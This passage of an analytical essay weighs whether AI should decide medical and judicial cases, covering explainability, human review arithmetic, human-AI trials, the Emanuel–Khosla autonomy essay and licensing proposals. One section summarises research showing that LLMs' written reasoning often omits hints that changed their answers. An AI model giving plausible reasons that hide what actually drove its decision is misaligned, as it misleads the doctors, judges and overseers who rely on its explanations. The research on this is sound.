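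He argued that this denied him due process. The court disagreed, partly because he could check the facts that went into the score and partly because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required reports to judges to include warnings about the tool's limits. The warnings give a judge reason to be cautious, but they are of limited use because the judge still can't tell from them whether this defendant's score is too high.

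The secrecy in *Loomis* was commercial, and a law could have ended it. It may not have protected anything very valuable. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS from two facts, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. An LLM is harder to explain, because even a developer who publishes all its internal numbers can't tell from them why it gave a particular answer.

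#### London's argument from medicine

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that explanations matter less in medicine than people think. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Medicine accepts such treatments because careful studies show that they work. London adds that theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation can be less reliable than a good trial. He would therefore ask for evidence that a system is accurate for a specific use, without insisting on an explanation of how it reaches its decisions.

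The history of flecainide, one of the drugs Utah removed from Doctronic's list, supports him. Doctors used to give it to some patients after heart attacks because it suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can be fatal. That explanation was sensible, but a large trial found that flecainide and a similar drug more than doubled the number of deaths.

London's argument is strong for reading a mammogram, where later tests show whether the reading was right. It is weaker for the woman's water pill. A trial may show that the system is safe on average, but her doctor could have caught the error if the system had stated its assumption about the pill. The argument hardly applies to sentencing, because no later test shows that a six-year sentence was correct, and a defendant can't use the judge's accuracy rate to challenge it.

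#### What LLMs leave out

Experiments have shown that the reasons an LLM gives can leave out what produced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, even when A was wrong, and they justified the choice with plausible reasons that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

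Later models that reason at length before answering had the same fault. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, still warn that an LLM's explanation may omit the findings behind its decision.

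Decision2Care writes no explanation of its decisions and is meant to be checked through records and repeated runs instead. At each step it gives every option a probability, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. For one patient with pain in the upper abdomen, it put the chance of a clot in the lung at 45% after an abdominal scan and 96% after a chest scan, so a reviewer can see that the chest scan was decisive.

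A reviewer can also remove a piece of evidence and run the case again. Without two blood tests that detect damage to the pancreas, the system's accuracy in diagnosing an inflamed pancreas fell by 54 percentage points. Removing the scans or the routine blood tests didn't change its accuracy. This comparison is better evidence of what the system relied on than any explanation it could have written.

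Decision2Care was less accurate than the best LLM agent tested, getting 86.5% of 546 emergency cases right compared with 91.7%, though more than half of that gap came from one disease. The method shows which evidence affected a decision, but not whether that evidence should have affected it. It also needs a list of options to choose from, which a doctor usually has but a judge deciding what counts as "reasonable wear" may not.

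Human judges don't reliably report what influenced their decisions either. In the war-crimes experiment, their opinions never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have swayed them. Appeal courts mostly don't need to know, because they ask whether the stated reasons legally justify the result. An LLM's reasons can pass or fail the same test. But the test won't detect a judge or model that reaches a lawful result because of a defendant's nationality and then gives respectable reasons for it.

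With AI, a court could test for this directly by letting the defence change the defendant's nationality, keep everything else the same, and run the case many times to see whether the sentence changed. If COMPAS had been open to such tests, Loomis could have found out how much each of his answers raised his score, even if the company had kept its formula secret.

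## Whether keeping AI in a supporting role improves decisions

The argument's third premise is that a decision-maker without human qualities should only assist one who has them. People usually defend this arrangement as safer, because a human reviewer can catch the machine's mistakes. But the reviewer may also overrule the machine when it is right, and if she does that too often, her review makes decisions worse overall.

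### How a reviewer can lower accuracy

Suppose an AI system decides whether to renew each of 1,000 prescriptions and gets 50 of them wrong. A doctor reviews all 1,000 decisions. She corrects 30 of the 50 errors but also overrules 19 of the 950 correct decisions. That leaves 39 errors, 11 fewer than the AI made alone. A more suspicious doctor corrects the same 30 errors but overrules 57 correct decisions, which leaves 77 errors, 27 more than the AI made alone.

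| AI's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors the doctor corrects | Right answers she overrules | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 (60%) | 19 (2%) | 39 |
| 50 | 30 (60%) | 30 (3.2%) | 50 |
| 50 | 30 (60%) | 57 (6%) | 77 |
| 10 | 6 (60%) | 20 (2%) | 24 |

The doctor's review helps only if she overrules more wrong answers than right ones. This is hard because right answers far outnumber wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the doctor overrules a share *c* of its wrong answers and a share *w* of its right ones, her review helps only if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When the AI is wrong 5% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 1%, she must be more than 99 times as likely. The doctor in the last row of the table overrules right and wrong answers at the same rates as the doctor in the first row,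 but she does more harm than good because the AI has improved.

Doctronic's physicians rejected about 90 of every 1,000 renewals that its AI recommended. If 50 of those 1,000 recommendations were wrong, at least 40 of the rejections were mistaken, and the physicians would have had to catch 45 of the 50 errors to prevent as many mistakes as they made.

However, this count treats all mistakes as equally bad. A patient whose safe renewal is held up may wait a day and make a phone call, while the woman on spironolactone spent nine days in hospital. If a missed danger does twenty times as much harm as a needless delay, a doctor can cause nearly twenty delays for every danger she catches and still do more good than harm. The case for a suspicious reviewer is weaker where mistakes in both directions are serious, as in sentencing. Review is also harder when a question has many possible answers, because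 a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

### Experiments that pair people with AI

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) describes an old rule of medical computing that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this rule in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by pooling 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

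The result depended heavily on which of them was better. Where people were better than AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where AI was better, the pair fell short of AI alone by 0.54. One team in the review had used the same experimental design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

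Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI's answer. The people judging hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to disagree with the AI.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most predate the use of LLMs, and many participants were students or online workers. The results are less discouraging for a supporting role than they first appear, because a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge should compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't, and AI helped on that kind of comparison.

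#### Doctors with chatbots

Access to an LLM did not clearly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one trial. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

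The scoring may have favoured the model. It gave points for listing the findings for and against each possible diagnosis, which is quick for an LLM but tedious for a doctor with an hour to fill in six grids. The researchers had also refined their instructions to GPT-4, while the doctors had no training in using it. Goh and colleagues warn against treating the result as a case for letting AI diagnose alone, since clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts. The doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed good answers, but the trial tested neither explanation, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

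In a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided what to do next for patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 did help this time, raising doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points, and that doctors using it spent about two minutes longer on each case.

The design of the tool also matters. In *From Tool to Teammate*, another randomised trial, the doctor and a customised GPT-4 each gave an opinion, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than either arrangement. This design closed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues had found between doctors using AI and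 the AI alone, but the doctors still didn't score higher than the AI.

A 2026 trial tested Prof. Valmed, diagnostic software certified by European regulators. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 82 doctors at seven hospitals first diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases unaided, then tried again with either the software or conventional resources. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional resources. Doctors using the software were faster, taking 94 seconds per case compared with 206 for the others.

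Halving the time without adding mistakes is a real benefit if the doctor spends the saved time on patients, though Yesil Science calls this a way of making confident mistakes faster. The software also wasn't accurate enough to help much. ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that the software alone was right 33.3% of the time, the same as the doctors who used it.

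Pairing people with AI can work even when the people are inexperienced. In a trial by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, medical students with an LLM diagnosed rheumatology cases more accurately than students with conventional resources, and more accurately than the LLM alone. The students with the LLM took 505 seconds per case instead of 287, and may have used the extra time to check its answers.

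### Where support has helped patients or clinicians

The best evidence for a supporting role comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening in nearly 106,000 women. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. For half of the women in the trial, AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist then read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

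In the final results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do.

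AusDoc's headline figure, a 12% drop in interval cancers with AI, is less certain. Interval cancers appear between screenings, after a woman has been told that her mammogram was clear, so they are a good measure of what screening misses. The trial found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial shows that AI did not make screening meaningfully worse by this measure, but it hasn't yet shown an improvement.

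AI led one part of this process, because its score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but it only advised on whether the woman had cancer. This division let radiologists spend their time where a second opinion was most likely to matter. The trial did not test AI without radiologists, so it can't show whether they improved on what AI would have done alone.

#### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

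Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and treat everything from coughs to high blood pressure. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses an LLM to check the officers' notes during the visit. It shows a green light if it finds nothing wrong and a yellow one for moderate concerns. A red light interrupts the officer, who has to read the warning before continuing but can then ignore it. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who says the tool helped her catch a child's heart defect and that she would otherwise have sent the child home.

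*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits, some with an AI decision support tool and some without. Doctors who reviewed the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the model.

A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), had less encouraging results. It followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Officers with AI were again more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose officers did not have AI. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated five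 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

The trial may have missed a small benefit from the AI, because most patients had infections, few got worse within two weeks, and Penda's care was already fairly good. Supporting the officers with AI cost about four US cents per patient, and they spent about fifteen cents less per patient on antibiotics. There is good evidence that AI improved the decisions officers recorded, but much weaker evidence that it improved patients' health.

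#### Why some pairings work better

These results differ from those of the laboratory experiments partly because the researchers made different comparisons. MASAI and the Penda studies compared people using AI with people working without it, while Vaccaro and colleagues also compared human-AI pairs with AI alone. A tool can improve people's decisions even if the pair does no better than the AI would alone.

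How people and AI share the work also matters. In most of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the AI and the person each answered the whole question, and the person then chose between the answers. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task in advance, as MASAI partly did. The pairs in those three did slightly better than the person or the AI alone, though this could be chance.

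Penda also learned that officers should not have to ask for help. An earlier version of AI Consult required them to click a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. A doctor using a chatbot has the same problem, because she must suspect a gap in her knowledge before she can ask about it.

People may also need to learn when they were wrong in order to work well with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's review and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. When participants saw the AI's explanations but never learned the right answers, human–AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants got both explanations and answers, pairs tended to do better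 by about 0.30 standard deviations, though the estimate is uncertain and no experiment had varied only the feedback.

If feedback is what matters, judges and emergency doctors are both at a disadvantage. An emergency doctor may never learn what happened to a patient they sent home. Hospitals could tell doctors the outcomes of cases where they overrode the AI, which would be useful even if AI never took a leading role.

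### Trusting AI too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise protected them only partly.

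In the 1,000-prescription example, automation bias reduces the number of errors the doctor corrects. If she agreed with everything, the result would be no worse than AI alone, but her review would waste time and falsely reassure patients. The bias does more damage when the AI is less accurate than she is, because she can then abandon her own correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

Showing the doctor how the AI reached its answer doesn't necessarily help. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, showed three doctors the reasoning of two versions of OpenAI's o3 model on 315 cases. In 84% of cases, the doctors preferred the version that looked things up and showed its sources, but they sometimes ranked its wrong answers highest. This is weak evidence of over-reliance, because they had to rank one of three answers highest even if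 all three were wrong.

The opposite mistake, often called algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The Kenyan trial found much of this. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed only 195 of the alerts and ignored 232. The panel judged 716 of the responses unjustified. Even if that included all 195 cases where officers fully followed the alert, they had ignored at least part of the advice in the other 521.

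Telling doctors to be more sceptical would reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. A reviewer has to be sceptical in the cases where the AI is wrong, and identifying those cases requires information the AI doesn't have.

### How judges use risk scores

American judges have worked with computer-generated risk scores for years, so there is evidence on how judges use them, though these scores come from statistical tools, not LLMs.

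In 2011, Kentucky began to require judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without cash bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges often overrode this default. Releases rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants with the same score. Keeping a human in charge therefore allowed some unequal treatment that a common score might have reduced.

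Most overrides don't seem to rest on better information either. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of bail decisions by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. This is close to what Meehl expected, since a few judges recognise real "broken legs", the rare facts that justify an override, and most see too many. A court could in principle let only the successful judges override the algorithm.

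Still, the scores are not always better than the judges. In a Wisconsin county, researchers randomly decided whether a judge would see a defendant's score before setting bail. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues report in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024) that seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, and that replacing the judge with either the score or an LLM would have made them less accurate.

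Judges also sometimes override risk scores for reasons other than prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no solid evidence that this reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are the most likely to reoffend. The judges were following a long tradition of treating young people as less to blame for what they do, though their leniency would be a mistake if the only goal were to predict crime. Many people would want an AI judge to follow that tradition too.

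### Whether reliance erodes skill

Keeping AI in a supporting role assumes that the professional in charge can do the job, but relying on AI may erode her skills over time, which is known as deskilling. The best-known medical evidence comes from four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopy, where it highlights possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

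If deskilling caused the whole drop, it made doctors miss a growth in about one patient in seventeen. These were experienced doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But nobody randomised the introduction of AI, so the patients or the workload may have changed at the same time. Even with AI, the doctors' detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced. AI usually raises detection in trials, so something other than lost skill probably explains part of the drop.

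AI might also teach the clinicians who use it. During the first Penda study, the share of visits in which an officer's notes initially set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. The officers may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned what to type to avoid the alert. A test without AI, like the one in Poland, would help distinguish between these explanations.

Deskilling weakens the case for keeping AI in a supporting role, because doctors who rely on AI may become worse at supervising it. But they would presumably lose their skills even faster if AI took over the work completely.

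### The case for AI without doctors

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist who once advised the White House, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla put these findings together in a much-disputed essay in JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, in August 2026. They wrote *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* with Khosla's son Neal and with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow. Their argument runs:

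1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors risk losing their skills.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors and AI together.
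4. So AI alone is likely to provide the best care at these tasks, and could be ready for some, maybe many, uses by 2030.

The evidence for the claim about the five tasks is strongest for diagnosis from a written record, where several models have beaten doctors. It is weaker for gathering information, where much of it comes from actors or simulated patients. For chronic disease, Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a trial in which people with type 2 diabetes reached the right insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. These were real patients, but there were only 32 of them. The system also followed dosing rules that doctors had set in advance, so the trial shows the value of frequent adjustments more than it shows AI's judgement.

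The prediction that the gap will widen is plausible, mostly because AI is improving fast. Many of the models in the cited studies are already out of date. There is much less evidence that doctors are losing their skills.

The essay relies on the review by Vaccaro and colleagues for the claim that doctors will make AI perform worse. The review supports this claim on average, but not in every case. Roemer's students improved on an LLM, and few of the experiments gave people any feedback. The essay's comparison with chess also counts partly against the claim. No unaided human has beaten a top computer since 2005, but AI alone surpassed the best teams of humans and computers only by 2017, so people could still improve a computer's play for about twelve years after they could no longer beat it.

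Emanuel argues in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one. The arithmetic is right, because to fix more errors than she introduced, the doctor would have to be more than 999 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. But nobody has shown that AI is that accurate at any of the five tasks as a whole. MIRA was right in 87.8% of the cases it shared with doctors, and at that level a reviewer needs to be only a little over seven times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. The argument may well hold for very accurate systems but be premature for present ones.

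#### The replies

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected to both the evidence and the conclusion. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), he pointed out that some of the studies were only simulations and that others contradicted the essay. He also cited research showing that most patients struggle to get the medical advice they need from chatbots. Emanuel replied that he was predicting what AI would do in four years. That is a fair answer about AI's ability, but a forecast can't justify changing who makes the decisions today.

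Whyte's deeper objection, quoted in The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, is that Emanuel may be right about the tasks but "medicine is not a collection of tasks." In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he also asked whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine at all. His objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. Reading a mammogram is a separate task, and a hospital can give it to whoever does it best. For the man who refuses bowel surgery because of his father, finding out what he fears is hard to separate from deciding what to recommend.

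Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, argued in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that medicine has often improved what it measures without improving care. He gave the Kenyan trial as an example, and he wants comparisons in real care that measure what happens to patients.

Emanuel could blame the humans for the disappointing result in Ranji's example, because the trial tested officers who could ignore the AI and often did. But nobody knows whether AI alone would have done better there. Ranji's main point still holds, because most of the evidence for AI alone is also about getting the right answer on paper.

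The people who wrote the essay have money at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual clinic that his son runs. The Medical Republic reports that Emanuel is a partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health-care holdings, and criticizes a press release for calling the opinion piece a "peer-reviewed study". These interests are a good reason to check the evidence closely, but they don't refute the argument. Whyte has an interest too, since he represents doctors whose work is in question.

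#### What the argument leaves out besides accuracy

Even if AI became more accurate at all five tasks, the comparison would leave out some factors, including how serious the remaining errors are. A system that makes fewer mistakes than a doctor could still do more harm if its mistakes were worse. Medical Economics reports that adversarial tests still show LLMs to be unpredictable in some circumstances. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy might be worth keeping if she reliably stops rare fatal errors.

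Another is the patient's own view of what matters, as with the man choosing a treatment for early prostate cancer. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine, argues more broadly in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that the essay gives too little weight to what doctors offer besides diagnosis and choice of treatment, and to how much patients will go on valuing it, though he agrees that AI will eventually learn to make sense of messy real cases. Someone also has to answer for the decision, but a doctor who signs without real control may only be there to take the blame.

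Emanuel himself accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers offline. If AI handles the ordinary cases, those doctors will get little practice, so hospitals would have to pay them to keep doing some work that AI does better, and decide which patients they should practise on.

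## What would justify giving AI more authority

Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI to be ready for some medical tasks by 2030, but a regulator who agrees still has to decide what evidence to require. In October 2026 the doctor and writer Bertalan Mesko asked his LinkedIn followers when the FDA might let AI prescribe without human intervention. Of the 348 who answered, 36% said never and 34% said within two to five years (Mesko, 2026, *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*). Progress may be faster or slower than expected, so a predicted date is of little use to anyone who has to approve a system. Several researchers have proposed tests instead.

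### Volokh's panel of retired judges

The most developed test for AI judges is the Modified John Henry Test, from *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019). Volokh thinks a judge is compassionate if its decisions are. In his test, the AI and perhaps ten average human judges write opinions on the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. If the AI's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do, Volokh would let the AI decide cases.

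He uses persuasion as the test because experts disagree about which legal answers are correct, and a standard like "reasonable wear" has no set of right answers to check against. Readers can still say whether an opinion convinced them. An AI judge could work this way too, by drafting the best opinion for each possible result and issuing the one it predicts will persuade the most readers.

A persuasive account of the facts can be false, so Volokh proposes a separate test for fact-finding. The AI and experienced judges would watch recordings of witnesses in cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence emerged later. The organisers would count how often each got the facts right.

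Volokh would introduce AI judges gradually. An AI would first draft opinions for human judges, who would promote it if they almost never had to change its work, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. AI could decide arbitrations before it decides court cases, because both sides can agree to arbitration. A consumer group and a business group might agree on test cases and acceptable results before either trusted the system. He thinks AI judges in American courts would require constitutional changes.

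The weakness of the test is that a good enough advocate can persuade people of either side. Volokh replies that if the panel is really persuaded, it already believes the result is correct. But the panel might have believed the opposite if it had read an AI opinion for the other side. The human judges' opinions give some protection, since a few may reach the other result, though perhaps less skilfully. The organisers could check by showing half the panel the AI's best opinion for the losing side. If that opinion also persuaded its readers, the organisers would know that the AI writes persuasively, but they would have learned little about whether it picks the right result.

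In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) predicts that the public will become more cynical about judicial opinions as AI makes persuasive ones easy to produce. If so, passing Volokh's test will reassure people less as AI gets better at it. Ten cases is also a very small sample. The models that Katz and Zamir studied could do well on ten ordinary disputes and still mishandle the landlord in intensive care.

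### Licensing AI as a practitioner

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) suggests licensing LLMs roughly as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying spots on a lung scan. LLMs are harder to regulate as devices because they can attempt almost any task, and because one company may build the model, another adapt it and a third add a plug-in.

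Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a licensing system for clinical AI. The AI would have to pass an examination for each task and then serve a "residency", a supervised trial in accredited health systems. Its licence would specify what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy, and a hospital could allow it less. It would retake updated tests every year. A board could put it on probation, require repairs, or suspend or revoke the licence. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk tasks. The developer would become liable as the AI gained autonomy in lower-risk tasks, so liability would move away from the doctor at about the point where she stops controlling the decision.

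Emanuel and Wachter later disagreed about whether AI alone would give the best care, but in April 2026 they both supported a similar scheme in an article with the health economist Alon Bergman. According to Penn LDI, the AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. After a supervised period, it would get a licence for a year or two. In a rural clinic that had lost its doctors, the AI could interview patients and suggest what to do next, but a clinician would still have to be involved in any prescription.

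The examination is the weakest part of these proposals. A medical student who scores well can almost certainly do many things the examination doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient is too frightened to listen, because these abilities tend to go together in people. They don't have to in AI, as the study of prenatal diagnosis showed, so most of the evidence for giving an AI more authority has to come from the supervised period.

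Sources also disagree about what to license. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* describes a licence for the base model, the general system that other companies build on. Bergman argues that the risk arises where a clinic uses the AI, and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning tool, as proof that a vendor's good results may not carry over to a hospital's own patients. If he is right, a licence for the base model is weak evidence of how a version with new instructions will perform in a different clinic. An editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls licensing a clever thought experiment but warns that someone must first settle who is responsible and whether regulators have the expertise.

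Utah's phases look somewhat like a medical residency, but Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls them a "flawed regulatory playbook". He wants states to set clear standards themselves rather than leave the terms to developers.

### Knowing when to hand over a case

A licence covers a whole system, while *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sets minimum conditions for each decision an AI prescriber makes. The AI must state how confident it is, and that confidence must match its accuracy. If its confidence falls below a threshold, it must abstain and pass the case to a clinician. It must also record its reasons so that people can later work out who was at fault.

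They also distinguish two causes of doubt. When the medical evidence doesn't favour any one treatment, the clinician should see the options side by side. When the AI was trained on too few similar cases, the clinician should see the patient's data with no recommendation, because she might follow a worthless one.

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers, three quarters of them doctors, about these ideas. Of the respondents, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without a calibrated mechanism for handing over doubtful cases. On a five-point scale comparing safety with that of an AI that never hands over cases, they rated an AI with a calibrated mechanism 3.71 and one with an uncalibrated mechanism 2.06. So they thought an unreliable safeguard was worse than none, perhaps because it would make people less careful. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to set the threshold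 for handing over cases.

Most of the prescribers surveyed still opposed AI prescribing. For patients without complex conditions, 23.5% supported AI refilling low-risk drugs without a clinician's sign-off, and support for new prescriptions was 5% or less. They answered these questions before the survey described the hand-over mechanism, so nobody knows how many it would have persuaded. Most respondents came from one university hospital system. The survey is decent evidence of what these prescribers would demand, but it can't show that meeting their demands would make AI prescribing safe.

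LaRocco and colleagues argue that an AI meeting their conditions would resemble a heavily supervised support tool more than an autonomous agent. That depends on how often it abstains, since an AI that hands over one renewal in ten still leads on the other nine.

Calibration alone also guarantees less than it seems to. Suppose two systems each decide 1,000 renewals and get 50 wrong:

| System | Stated confidence | Renewals | Wrong |
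|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1,000 | 50 |
| B | 99% | 900 | 9 |
| B | 59% | 100 | 41 |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but A doesn't show a doctor which renewals to check. If B refers the 100 doubtful ones to a doctor, only nine errors go out unreviewed. A regulator should therefore ask how many of a system's errors fall among the cases it refers, as well as whether its confidence is accurate overall.

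Even B might have harmed the woman on spironolactone, because the AI had no information suggesting that its guess about her water pill was wrong. A record of the guess would have helped investigators afterwards, but it would not have protected her.

### How many cases are enough

An AI might renew 250 prescriptions under supervision without the reviewing doctors finding a serious error. If its true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible after such a run is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. That value is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

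| Cases without a serious error | True rate could be as high as | Where Utah uses the number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nolla's first stage, in one account |
| 250 | 1.2% | Doctronic's first stage, now for each group of drugs |
| 500 | 0.6% | Nolla's second stage, in the same account |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Doctronic's second stage |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | Neither pilot |

These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. Utah's early stages are good at exposing a dangerous system. One that made serious errors in 2% of cases would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 250 without any. But a system with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through 78% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so 98% of the time, so the first stage does little to distinguish them. If each renewed a million prescriptions a year, the former would make about 1,000 serious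 errors and the latter about 100.

The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones, that reviewers notice every serious error, and that the AI stays the same. If reviewers notice only 60% of serious errors, the limit after 250 cases with no serious errors found rises from 1.2% to 2%. If reviewers notice every serious error and find one among the 250 cases, the limit is about 1.9%. A new version of the model arguably resets the count to zero, so frequent updates would make a low limit harder to establish.

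In Doctronic's last phase, doctors are to review 5–10% of renewals, so they would have reviewed 30,000 only after the AI had issued 300,000 to 600,000. If 1 in 1,000 renewals contained a serious error, the AI would have made 300 to 600 such errors by then, although the reviewers would probably have noticed the problem much earlier. Running the system on old records first would be cheaper and harm nobody, but old records don't contain the answers patients would have given to its questions.

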